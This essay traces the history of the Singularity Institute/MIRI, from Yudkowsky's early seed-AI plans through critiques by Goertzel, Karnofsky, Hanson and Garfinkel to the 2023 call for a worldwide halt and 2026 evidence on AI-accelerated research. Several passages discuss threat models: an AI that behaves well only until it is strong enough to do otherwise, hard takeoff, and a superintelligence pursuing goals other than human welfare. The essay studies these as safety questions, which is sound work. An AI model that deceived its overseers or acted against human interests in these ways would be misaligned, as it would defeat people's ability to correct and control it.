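Some details in Yudkowsky's essays seem to differ from what he wrote at the time. In the essay on 2001, he presents dropping the open-source plan as the one change he made after he accepted that AI could be dangerous. But his notes on the Plan at the time credited that change to his design of May 2000, which he probably published before he had any doubts. He also recalls not knowing in 2001 whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. Yet the safety book of that year includes a conversation with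 an AI that tries to turn the universe into copies of its "mommy and daddy". He may have thought that a more mature AI would see its mistake, but he was taking the danger more seriously than the phrase "contingency plan" suggests.

His 2004 account stressed what had stayed the same in his thinking, rather than the break he emphasized in 2008. He wrote that he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in his earlier work, and that he had "never made that error, not once" of trying to lay down commandments for an AI. The 2004 account is closer to the events, but he wrote it as the head of a project that still needed donors. The 2008 account is less flattering to him, and the documents support its main claim, that he went from confidence to stopping work in about two years.

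Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work. He told readers to assume that "anything from 2001 or earlier was written by a different person" with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". His disavowal covers the Plan, the first three versions of his design for a mind and *Creating Friendly AI*, and may cover the 2002 paper. It is fair for him to ask that these works not be treated as his present opinions, but they are still the best evidence of the Institute's intentions when it was raising money to carry them out.

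### What happened to the dates

Yudkowsky came to think safety was much harder than he had first estimated. In February 2002 he thought general intelligence would take eight times as much work as Friendliness. In the December 2004 message, he wrote that building a self-improving AI was "not an easy problem, but easier than FAI". If he now thought Friendliness would take at least as much work as general intelligence, his estimate of the safety work had risen at least eightfold relative to the work on intelligence.

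His view of when AI would arrive shows no sign of a similar change. He later explained that when he wrote the page for would-be programmers in about 2002, he had expected to use Java because he thought the Institute would start coding "in a few years". In the same message of December 2004, he complained that academics who had dared to suggest human-level AI within thirty years could not go on to consider bolder ideas, such as self-improving AI within ten. He plainly thought people should plan for the possibility of self-improving AI by 2014, though he did not say that he expected it.

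He no longer gave a date for the Institute's own AI. In the December message, he wrote that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it, and he did not yet know how to make an AI Friendly. But he still worried about how soon somebody else might build an AI. In the 2004 paper, he wrote that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", with "an unknown deadline". He thought faster computers would make it easier for careless programmers to build an AI by trial and error, but would not help at all with making it Friendly.

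## OpenCog, mathematics and the call for a halt, 2007 to 2026

In 2004 the Institute promised not to start any project with a major risk of human extinction until someone had proved that the result would be good. In January 2008, without any such proof, it began paying two programmers to work on OpenCog, an open-source general AI project led by Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind had collapsed in 2001. *The Open Cognition Project*, the project's front page from early 2009, names the two as Gustavo Gama, a full-time software engineer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer.

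The project's other founding sponsor was Goertzel's new company, Novamente, which donated code and designs dating from 2001 to 2007. In the summer of 2008, Google paid eleven students to work on the project through a scheme that supports open-source software, though Timelines calls them interns. About thirty people came to a developers' meeting that October.

OpenCog's programmers stored all the system's knowledge in one shared memory, the AtomSpace, and wrote separate programs that took turns reading from it and adding to it. One drew uncertain conclusions, another evolved small programs and kept the best, and a third turned English sentences into relations between words. For example, if the memory held the facts that Tom is a cat and most cats like fish, the first program could add that Tom probably likes fish, and any other program could then use that conclusion.

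This was close to the January 2000 plan, in which the Institute would publish a core and outside programmers would add to it. OpenCog's long-term goal was the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and it counted safety tools as part of that goal.

The Institute's decision to fund OpenCog is odd, because in January 2005 Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if Novamente ever finished its system. He later explained that he and Goertzel each considered the other mostly harmless, in his own case because he did not expect Goertzel to succeed. On that view the grant did not break the 2004 rule, but expecting a project to fail is a poor reason to fund it. Yudkowsky gave a better reason when he recalled that some people had refused to support an organisation that wrote no code. He wrote that the Institute funded OpenCog and nothing much changed.

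Goertzel also became the Institute's director of research, in 2007 according to Timelines. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he wrote that he had never directed any research there except OpenCog. Tyler Emerson left in early 2009, and under his successor, Michael Vassar, the Institute lost interest in OpenCog. Goertzel gave up the title in 2010 and stayed on as an adviser.

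OpenCog continued after the grant ended. As of 2025, its developers describe the AtomSpace as "active, stable and supported", and OpenCog's software page lists past work on robots, finance and genetics. The developers have not produced a general intelligence. Goertzel had misjudged the time needed before. In *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001), he expected a first version of that system within 9 to 24 months of finding new money.

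### Goertzel's objection to the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay after readers of his blog told him that building an AGI without a proof of safety was as good as killing everybody. He called this belief the Institute's "Scary Idea". He said he had never seen anyone set out a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four claims he had often heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
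2. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce something that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed a great deal over history and survived. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no firm view on how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI would end, and thought people would learn more by experimenting with early systems.

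Much of his case rests on the difference between showing that a disaster is possible and showing that it is likely. The difference matters, but less than he suggested. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance of going badly if it does, puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent. That is well short of "highly likely", but it is a much higher risk than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

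They might if staying behind were more dangerous. In the nanotechnology example, a hurried AI needed a 60 per cent chance of turning out well, and here it has a 75 per cent chance. Goertzel reasoned similarly. He suspected that advanced AI was humanity's best hope of surviving its other inventions, and thought nobody could stop technological progress anyway. Yudkowsky had made the same case in January 2000.

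Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine would depend on the laws of physics, which scientists revise, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any mind efficient enough to run on a real computer would have to be partly unpredictable. He thought GOLEM, a design he had sketched, came closer to provable safety than anything the Institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

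Instead, he wanted to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and develop a theory of machine ethics by studying their behavior. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. Studying these early systems would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it would not reliably catch the one Yudkowsky had described to Hibbard, an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Researchers would have many chances to notice and repair a problem if AI's abilities rose gradually, but they might have none if the rise was sudden. The two men therefore disagreed about method largely because they disagreed about speed.

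Goertzel added that most well-informed futurists, including Nick Bostrom, rejected the Scary Idea. But Bostrom, who was an adviser to the Institute's successor, later argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome.

The essay is also a first-hand account by a man who had just left the Institute's top research post. He wrote that, because of this belief, the Institute's research group was "not currently trying to do any practical AGI work".

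### The purpose on the tax forms after 2006

Until 2006 the Institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Timelines quotes the three statements of purpose that followed.

| Years | What the Institute would do about the AI itself | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2009 | "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support research and a community of researchers |
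| 2010 to 2012 | "develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The same, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
| 2013 to 2015 | "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" | Do research, raise awareness and give advice |

In 2007 the Institute still intended to produce an AI. Its new language about a research community suited an organisation that had begun holding public conferences and was about to fund OpenCog.

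The larger change came in 2010, the year the finished AI should have been running under the Plan. The Institute had previously undertaken to develop the AI itself, but now it undertook to develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe AI. "Particulars" is vague and could include a detailed design, and perhaps a working program, so the new wording did not rule out building one.

In 2013, the year it changed its name and turned to mathematics, the Institute's main aim became ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", whoever created it. Building a superintelligence remained one of its official purposes, but came last in a list of four activities. The Institute's statement does not specify when this would be necessary. The most likely case would be if somebody else were about to build an unsafe AI and the Institute believed it could finish a safe one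 first.

### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012 he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. As he understood it, the institute aimed either to build a Friendly AI or to give others the theory for doing so, and he thought its work was more likely to increase the danger from AI than to reduce it.

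Karnofsky began with a case that favoured the Institute, in which it had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that the AI's goals were safe, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if the Institute then switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, as still happened in cryptography after decades of practice. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that did no harm until it had changed a great deal. He thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

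Karnofsky was directly attacking the rule that theory must come before code. Yudkowsky had decided that programmers needed a theory because testing could not find the worst errors. Karnofsky answered that they could not trust a theory without testing it. Both claims can be true, in which case nobody should switch the machine on.

Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, compares many routes, scores them and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then carry out the winning action itself. He argued that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could build a superintelligent tool, ask it for help with safety, and avoid creating an agent until they understood what they were doing. He complained that the Institute had assumed that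 any general AI would be an agent.

His last main objection was that the Institute's picture of the future was too specific. Specialised programs might change the world so much before a general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

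Karnofsky also had many doubts about the organisation. Its staff spent much of their time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training, and published little research. They seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but had no outstanding achievements to support this. Thieves had taken $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably do more for its mission by withholding their money.

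Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered. In his reply that summer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and added more ways it could fail. He wrote that the idea might even be incoherent, because there is no proof that a mind can keep pursuing the same goals for ever, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. He argued that Karnofsky's pessimism about Friendly AI mattered only if tools were a real alternative, because otherwise any theory that reduced the risk was still worth having. He also thought that making a tool safe would require experts in Friendly AI.

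That last claim is stronger than it looks, because a superintelligent tool's plan may be much harder to judge than a driving route, which a driver can assess at a glance. Someone who asks the tool how to end a disease may get a plan with thousands of steps and have no way to foresee all its effects. Even without any intent to deceive, the tool may rank a harmful plan first if its scoring leaves out something people care about, and they may then carry out the plan themselves.

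Anyone with a good tool AI could also instruct it to act. Karnofsky had considered this and thought the remedy was to stop reckless people, who would ignore a theory of Friendliness anyway. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling programs that write and run code on their own. Tools may still have been the safer choice, but Karnofsky was wrong to expect them to be the normal form of advanced AI.

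After the essay, Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the Institute's successor $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. By February 2020 it had awarded the successor about $14 million in total.

### Can an AI trust its successor?

The Institute gave up two of its other activities as it turned to mathematics. In 2012 it moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and that December Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. The first of a series of workshops on logic, probability and "reflection", meaning a system's reasoning about itself, took place in November 2012, and by the end of 2013 there had been six. Nate Soares, then at Google, attended the sixth and was running the Institute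 eighteen months later.

One of the problems came from the old idea of seed AI. An AI that rewrites itself is in effect building a successor, and it should make sure the successor is safe. For example, an AI might act only when it has proved from a fixed set of axioms that an action is safe, and it might try to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule.

1. Before it builds the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
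2. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of a better successor is to find plans that it could not find itself.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: if the axioms prove that an action is safe, the action is safe.
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way.

Here □*P* means "the axioms prove *P*". Löb showed that if a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove □*P* → *P*, it can already prove *P*. If the AI could prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, it could prove it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be worthless. If its axioms are consistent, it can trust the successor only about actions that it has itself already proved safe, so it gains nothing from the successor's greater intelligence.

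The AI could avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms. An AI that started with a hundred levels of axioms would use them up in a hundred generations, while the 2001 safety design allowed an AI to make 50,000 improvements before it had to stop. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and found only partial solutions.

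In 2004 Yudkowsky ranked keeping an AI's goal unchanged while it modified itself as the easiest of his three main problems. In 2013 he and his colleagues could not solve it even for an imaginary AI that only proved theorems.

How much this matters for real machines is less certain. Muehlhauser discussed the new strategy in October 2013 with Karnofsky and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, which Open Philanthropy later published as *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Steinhardt disputed that AI researchers generally regarded reflection as an important problem, and doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. People trust colleagues who know more than they do without asking for a proof, and an AI that reasoned with probabilities might do the same.

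MIRI, as the Institute now called itself, made its best-known advance in that direction in September 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released *Logical Induction*. The paper describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, a computer that has not yet worked out some distant digit of pi should assign about a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. The method treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. A system that reasons this way learns, roughly, to trust its own later opinions without proving them correct, which is close to what the theorem-proving AI could not do. An outside expert in machine learning reviewed the paper very favourably, and Open Philanthropy cited the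 review when it gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017.

The method is much too slow for practical use. It was meant to clarify what good reasoning is, and it doesn't tell a programmer what goal to give an AI or how to give it that goal. Meanwhile, AI companies were making fast progress by training large neural networks on data, which is very different from reasoning from axioms. In July 2016, MIRI had announced a second line of research, on machine learning, but a year later it planned to do little of it because two of the researchers had left and another was on leave.

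### Research in private

In 2017 MIRI started new lines of research, and in November 2018 Soares announced that it would keep most of its results secret by default. Its staff feared that some discoveries would help other people build a dangerous AI sooner. Soares gave few details of the work but described its general aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without falling into nonsense.

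MIRI was also recruiting programmers again, fifteen years after Yudkowsky's appeal for "extremely bright" ones. The best known was Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who joined in August 2018 and was allowed to publish. There is no sign that the others were building a seed AI, but their work was secret, so outsiders could not rule it out.

In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported slow progress on the lines of research begun in 2017 and said that MIRI needed to change course. Because the work was secret, other researchers could learn little from its failure. MIRI's annual fundraiser had also shrunk, from $2.5 million in 2017 to about $600,000 in 2019. MIRI gave as possible reasons donors' difficulty in judging unpublished research, lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in tax law.

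In May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts of cryptocurrency worth nearly $20 million in total. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had thought that $10 million would be enough for the project if it had unlimited time. MIRI now had more than that, but it did not return to the project.

MIRI made one attempt to work with language models. In November 2021 it offered $200,000 for a collection of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million for a collection ten times as large. It hoped that a language model trained to write out its thoughts would be easier to understand. After long delays, MIRI closed the project in May 2024 because the field had changed.

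### The call for a halt

In March 2023 Yudkowsky responded in *Time* magazine to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought six months was far too little. "The moratorium on new large training runs needs to be indefinite and worldwide," he wrote, with no exceptions for governments or armies, though he did not expect anyone to impose it.

MIRI, which had dropped its outreach in 2013 to focus on mathematics, then reorganised around this demand. Its strategy update of January 2024 put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. That April it set up a small team to work on the technical side of regulation. In May, according to Timelines, it announced that its communications would aim to convince the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI systems anywhere in the world. A month later Garrabrant and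 the rest of the team working on the mathematics of agents left to continue independently.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to the general public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them. They conclude that a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly pursue goals other than human welfare, and would be able to achieve them.

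One objection is that the conclusion has stayed the same while the technology has changed completely. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2002 was to learn from billiard balls and its own code, whereas today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and might pick up human values from it. The book's defenders reply that the change makes matters worse, because even a program that people had designed and understood line by line would have been hard to make safe. A system can also learn about human values without holding them, as in the earlier example of the two AIs that predict the same results and score them differently. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human text guarantees safety, but it does not establish that training on such text has very little effect on a system's goals, which the near-certainty in the book's title depends on.

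As of 2026, MIRI still calls for a halt. Yudkowsky, who hoped to escape the notice of regulators when he wrote the Plan in January 2000, now wants governments to prevent anyone from building the kind of self-improving AI it proposed.

Much of what Yudkowsky asked for in *Time* resembles the scheme Hibbard had drafted for him in 2003, which included controls on large clusters of chips and an international inspectorate. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large clusters, limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, and sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. He had told Hibbard that inspectors would be no use because they could not tell a safe design from an unsafe one. A complete halt avoids that problem because inspectors only need to find the computers and measure how much computing people do on them.

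Whether governments could enforce a halt depends on how much computing a dangerous AI needs. When a reader suggested in 2012 that governments might ban the research, Muehlhauser replied in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that they could not enforce a ban. He wrote that AI research requires only "a few computers", whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and heavy equipment. By 2023 the most capable systems required thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a few computers.

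This advantage may not last. Yudkowsky wanted the limit on computing power to fall over time, because better methods would let people do more with less. If those methods halved the computing needed every year, the limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level in ten years. In January 2001 he believed that a seed AI could run on between 10^13 and 10^14 operations a second, less than a single advanced AI chip can now perform. If he was right, someone could eventually run one on equipment too small for inspectors to notice.

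## Arguments over what the failed schedule shows

In spring 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the best humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". Most readers could not check his reasons, so their trust in him depended partly on how good a forecaster they thought he was. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published that June, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed some of Yudkowsky's past mistakes. Garfinkel thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for years.

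Garfinkel took his two clearest cases from the Institute's early period. The first was an essay, last revised in 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected people to destroy the world with it. The second was the forecast that the Institute's AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020. Garfinkel also cited the claims for Flare, whose designers expected it to solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". He admitted that he had not evaluated Flare or properly read the papers on the architecture.

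Nanotechnology's failure to arrive by 2010 is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than the quotation suggests, because in the Plan he gave it only an even chance of arriving by then. The evidence from later years is stronger than it suggests. If the probability outside his main range is split equally, his figures imply only about a one-in-six chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2013, and nobody had built a molecular assembler by then or for years afterwards. The AI forecast failed more simply, because the Institute had not built a seed AI by the end of 2020. Garfinkel used this forecast, not the Plan's deadline of 2010, so pointing out that a deadline is not a prediction does not answer him.

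Garfinkel's other cases were easier to dispute. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 per cent. Garfinkel thought this was too high because the arguments for it still had large gaps, especially in their reliance on a sudden takeoff. Another case was about a mathematical argument on how rational agents behave, and Garfinkel later said he might leave it out.

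### Youth, retraction and selection

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and one commenter compared it to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered, in reflections added after the discussion of *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, that few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. Youth is a reasonable excuse for a bad guess about nanotechnology, but it does not cover another of Garfinkel's cases, the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, when Yudkowsky was 29.

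Yudkowsky had also disowned his writing from before 2003. Garfinkel replied that the essays disowning it explain why Yudkowsky took so long to fear AI, but do not examine his forecasting. That is broadly true of the 2008 essays. But Yudkowsky has since written that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, became general much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than he expects, which gives him little reason to worry less.

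Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked". Someone who makes forty predictions, each with 90 per cent confidence, should get about four wrong, so a critic's list of those four would not show that the person was overconfident. Garfinkel later explained that he had arrived at his examples by reading old papers and mailing lists. He had the impression that some dramatic belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, but he dropped this claim because he was not sure he could defend it.

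Two failed predictions were central to the Institute's plan in its first years. Fear of nanotechnology set the deadline, and Yudkowsky's belief that he could design a seed AI was the reason for having an institute. They therefore deserve more weight than a typical pair of failed predictions. But they are still only two, and Yudkowsky made both within about two years.

His mistakes also went in different directions. He was too pessimistic about nanotechnology and far too optimistic about the goals of a superintelligence, and he underestimated deep learning. He was confident each time, which is a reason to be somewhat less sure than his present near-certainty, but it does not show that AI will arrive later than he thinks or be easy to make safe.

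Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that cautious people have cleaner records partly because they make fewer big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for this and still giving his general outlook considerable weight. If Yudkowsky thought the main claims behind his research were 90 per cent likely to be right, and everyone else said 10 per cent, Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent and give it 30 per cent of the weight, for a combined estimate of 20.5 per cent. The research would then look about twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely change a funding decision in a field this uncertain.

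Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that the exact probability can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is 50 per cent, it helps in half of them. Shah's point matters most for choosing between risks, and Ngo's for choosing which ideas to study.

Ngo also thought the number of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, who had moved towards Yudkowsky's views was strong evidence in his favour. That evidence is weaker if they moved because they trusted him, which Garfinkel believed was often the case. The failed schedule is a good reason to discount the probabilities Yudkowsky states, but not to skip his arguments, because whether a superintelligence would share human goals does not depend on what he thought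 about nanotechnology in 1999.

### The debate with Hanson

The Institute was also wrong about method, and setting later dates would not have corrected that mistake. The page for would-be programmers, which Garfinkel quotes, describes a trade-off in which a deeper theory of AI reduces the time and the number of people a project needs. Yudkowsky thought the Institute's latest theory might let the project "get by with fewer people", if they were brilliant enough.

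Yudkowsky defended a similar belief against Hanson in blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement," meaning that a small programming team finds some deep insights, adds them to what others have published, and writes an AI intelligent enough to reprogram itself.

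Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the best ones to itself and use them to make better ones, until it can suddenly emerge and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. His team's 1968 demonstration introduced the public to the computer mouse and to working hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart correctly foresaw much of the future years before other people, and he had skilled staff. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands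 of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's January 2000 plan had relied on such a community, so Hanson's objection applies much more to the private team that replaced it. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools did little to improve the minds of the people using them. He argued that a program that rewrote itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements.

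In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them, which makes it possible to see what had survived.

| Question | The Institute, 2000 to 2002 | Yudkowsky, December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could build the AI? | At first an industry, then a private team | Researchers with deep insights; a few programmers could teach it |
| How much computing would it need? | 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second | Fewer operations than a human brain, if well designed |
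| How fast would it rise? | Possibly within hours | Fast, though even two years would support the argument |
| Would it be good by default? | At first, almost certainly | No |
| When? | Most likely 2008 or 2010 | No date in the list |

The belief in a small team thus lasted longer than both the schedule and the old confidence about goals. It depended on another item in the list, the claim that intelligence is mostly "architecture", the general design that lets a mind learn. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly "content", the huge stock of knowledge, routines and strategies that a mind has picked up. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mainly from the number of people in it doing specific things. He added that Lenat, whose Eurisko Yudkowsky admired more than any other AI program,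 agreed with him about content.

Yudkowsky argued mainly from a comparison with chimpanzees, which have almost the same brain areas as people but do not outperform them in any branch of science by knowing more. To him, a small change in architecture had apparently made all the difference. Hanson replied that people had become powerful by accumulating culture over a very long time, and that even a group with better brains would lose to everyone else if it had to start alone in a forest. Yudkowsky also said that the human brain mostly has larger versions of the same areas, so the comparison supports building a bigger mind at least as much as finding a clever new design.

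Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated, because it has to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights. Garfinkel answered in a footnote to his essay that a short program may still need a vast amount of computing before it becomes intelligent. Hanson had pointed out that such a program can also be very hard to find. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's visible flaws left plenty of room for improvement, and Hanson replied that he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

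Garfinkel's account of the debate is unfair on one point. He writes that Yudkowsky thought the economy might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson had raised that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before the AI reached the critical point. Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky's reply in another footnote and says, reasonably, that the prediction was still extreme.

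Yudkowsky later became less particular about where the work should happen. In the 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he said it did not necessarily have to be in "MIRI's basement". But he had never had much hope of approaching some random AI project just before it destroyed the world and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He still thought people who understood the theory would have to be involved from much earlier.

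### What large-scale training shows about the method

The general AI systems of 2026 come from well-funded companies that train neural networks on huge amounts of text and then on tasks. The way these systems were built is much better evidence about the Institute's method than the Institute's own failure, because the Institute never got far enough to try its method. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because AI systems have become "black boxes" that nobody designed in the way he had intended.

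Hanson was closer to the truth about content. A language model gets much of its ability from what people have written, and companies need large data centres to train one. But Hanson did not foresee this kind of AI either. He had praised Cyc, Lenat's project to have people write down common-sense knowledge for a computer. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end. Yudkowsky had dismissed it because he thought intelligence meant being able to learn many things, not having a record of them. Deep learning fits that view well, though it needs far more examples and computing than he expected.

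Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 years at 10^14 operations a second, the top of Yudkowsky's January 2001 estimate for a seed AI. A run a tenth of that size would take more than 3,000 years. His estimate was for running a mind that learned efficiently, not for training a network. The disagreement is over his belief that a good design would make such training unnecessary.

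McCandlish also gave Yudkowsky's side some support, writing that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, not just more computing, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. The company had recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold for covering large developers' models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the claim covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

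Good ideas, then, matter a great deal. It does not follow that a few people could have found them in a basement, because researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the rate of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

On this formula, a team with a thousandth of a rival's computing and the same amount of labour would progress at about 1/22 of the rival's speed. To keep up, its researchers would have to do about 285 times as much work. The formula is only a rough guide over so wide a range, but the staff would need extraordinary ability to make up the difference.

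Some ideas would not look promising on a small computer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a technique that might save only about a tenth of the computing in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A small team might test it, see almost no benefit and drop it.

None of this proves that a mind like the one Yudkowsky wanted is impossible. Large-scale training worked first, but a method that needs much less computing may exist. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, it would take about fifteen years for a run of 10^26 operations to shrink to one that his imagined computer could finish in a year. The people who found that method would probably have experimented on much larger machines.

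### What AI research by AI shows about self-improvement

The feedback loop at the centre of the Institute's plans has fared better. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, although the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

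A computer can check the answers to these tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. The Plan had left open how an AI would decide what is worth trying, and deciding this was still among the models' weaker skills as of November 2026.

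AI is nevertheless speeding up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

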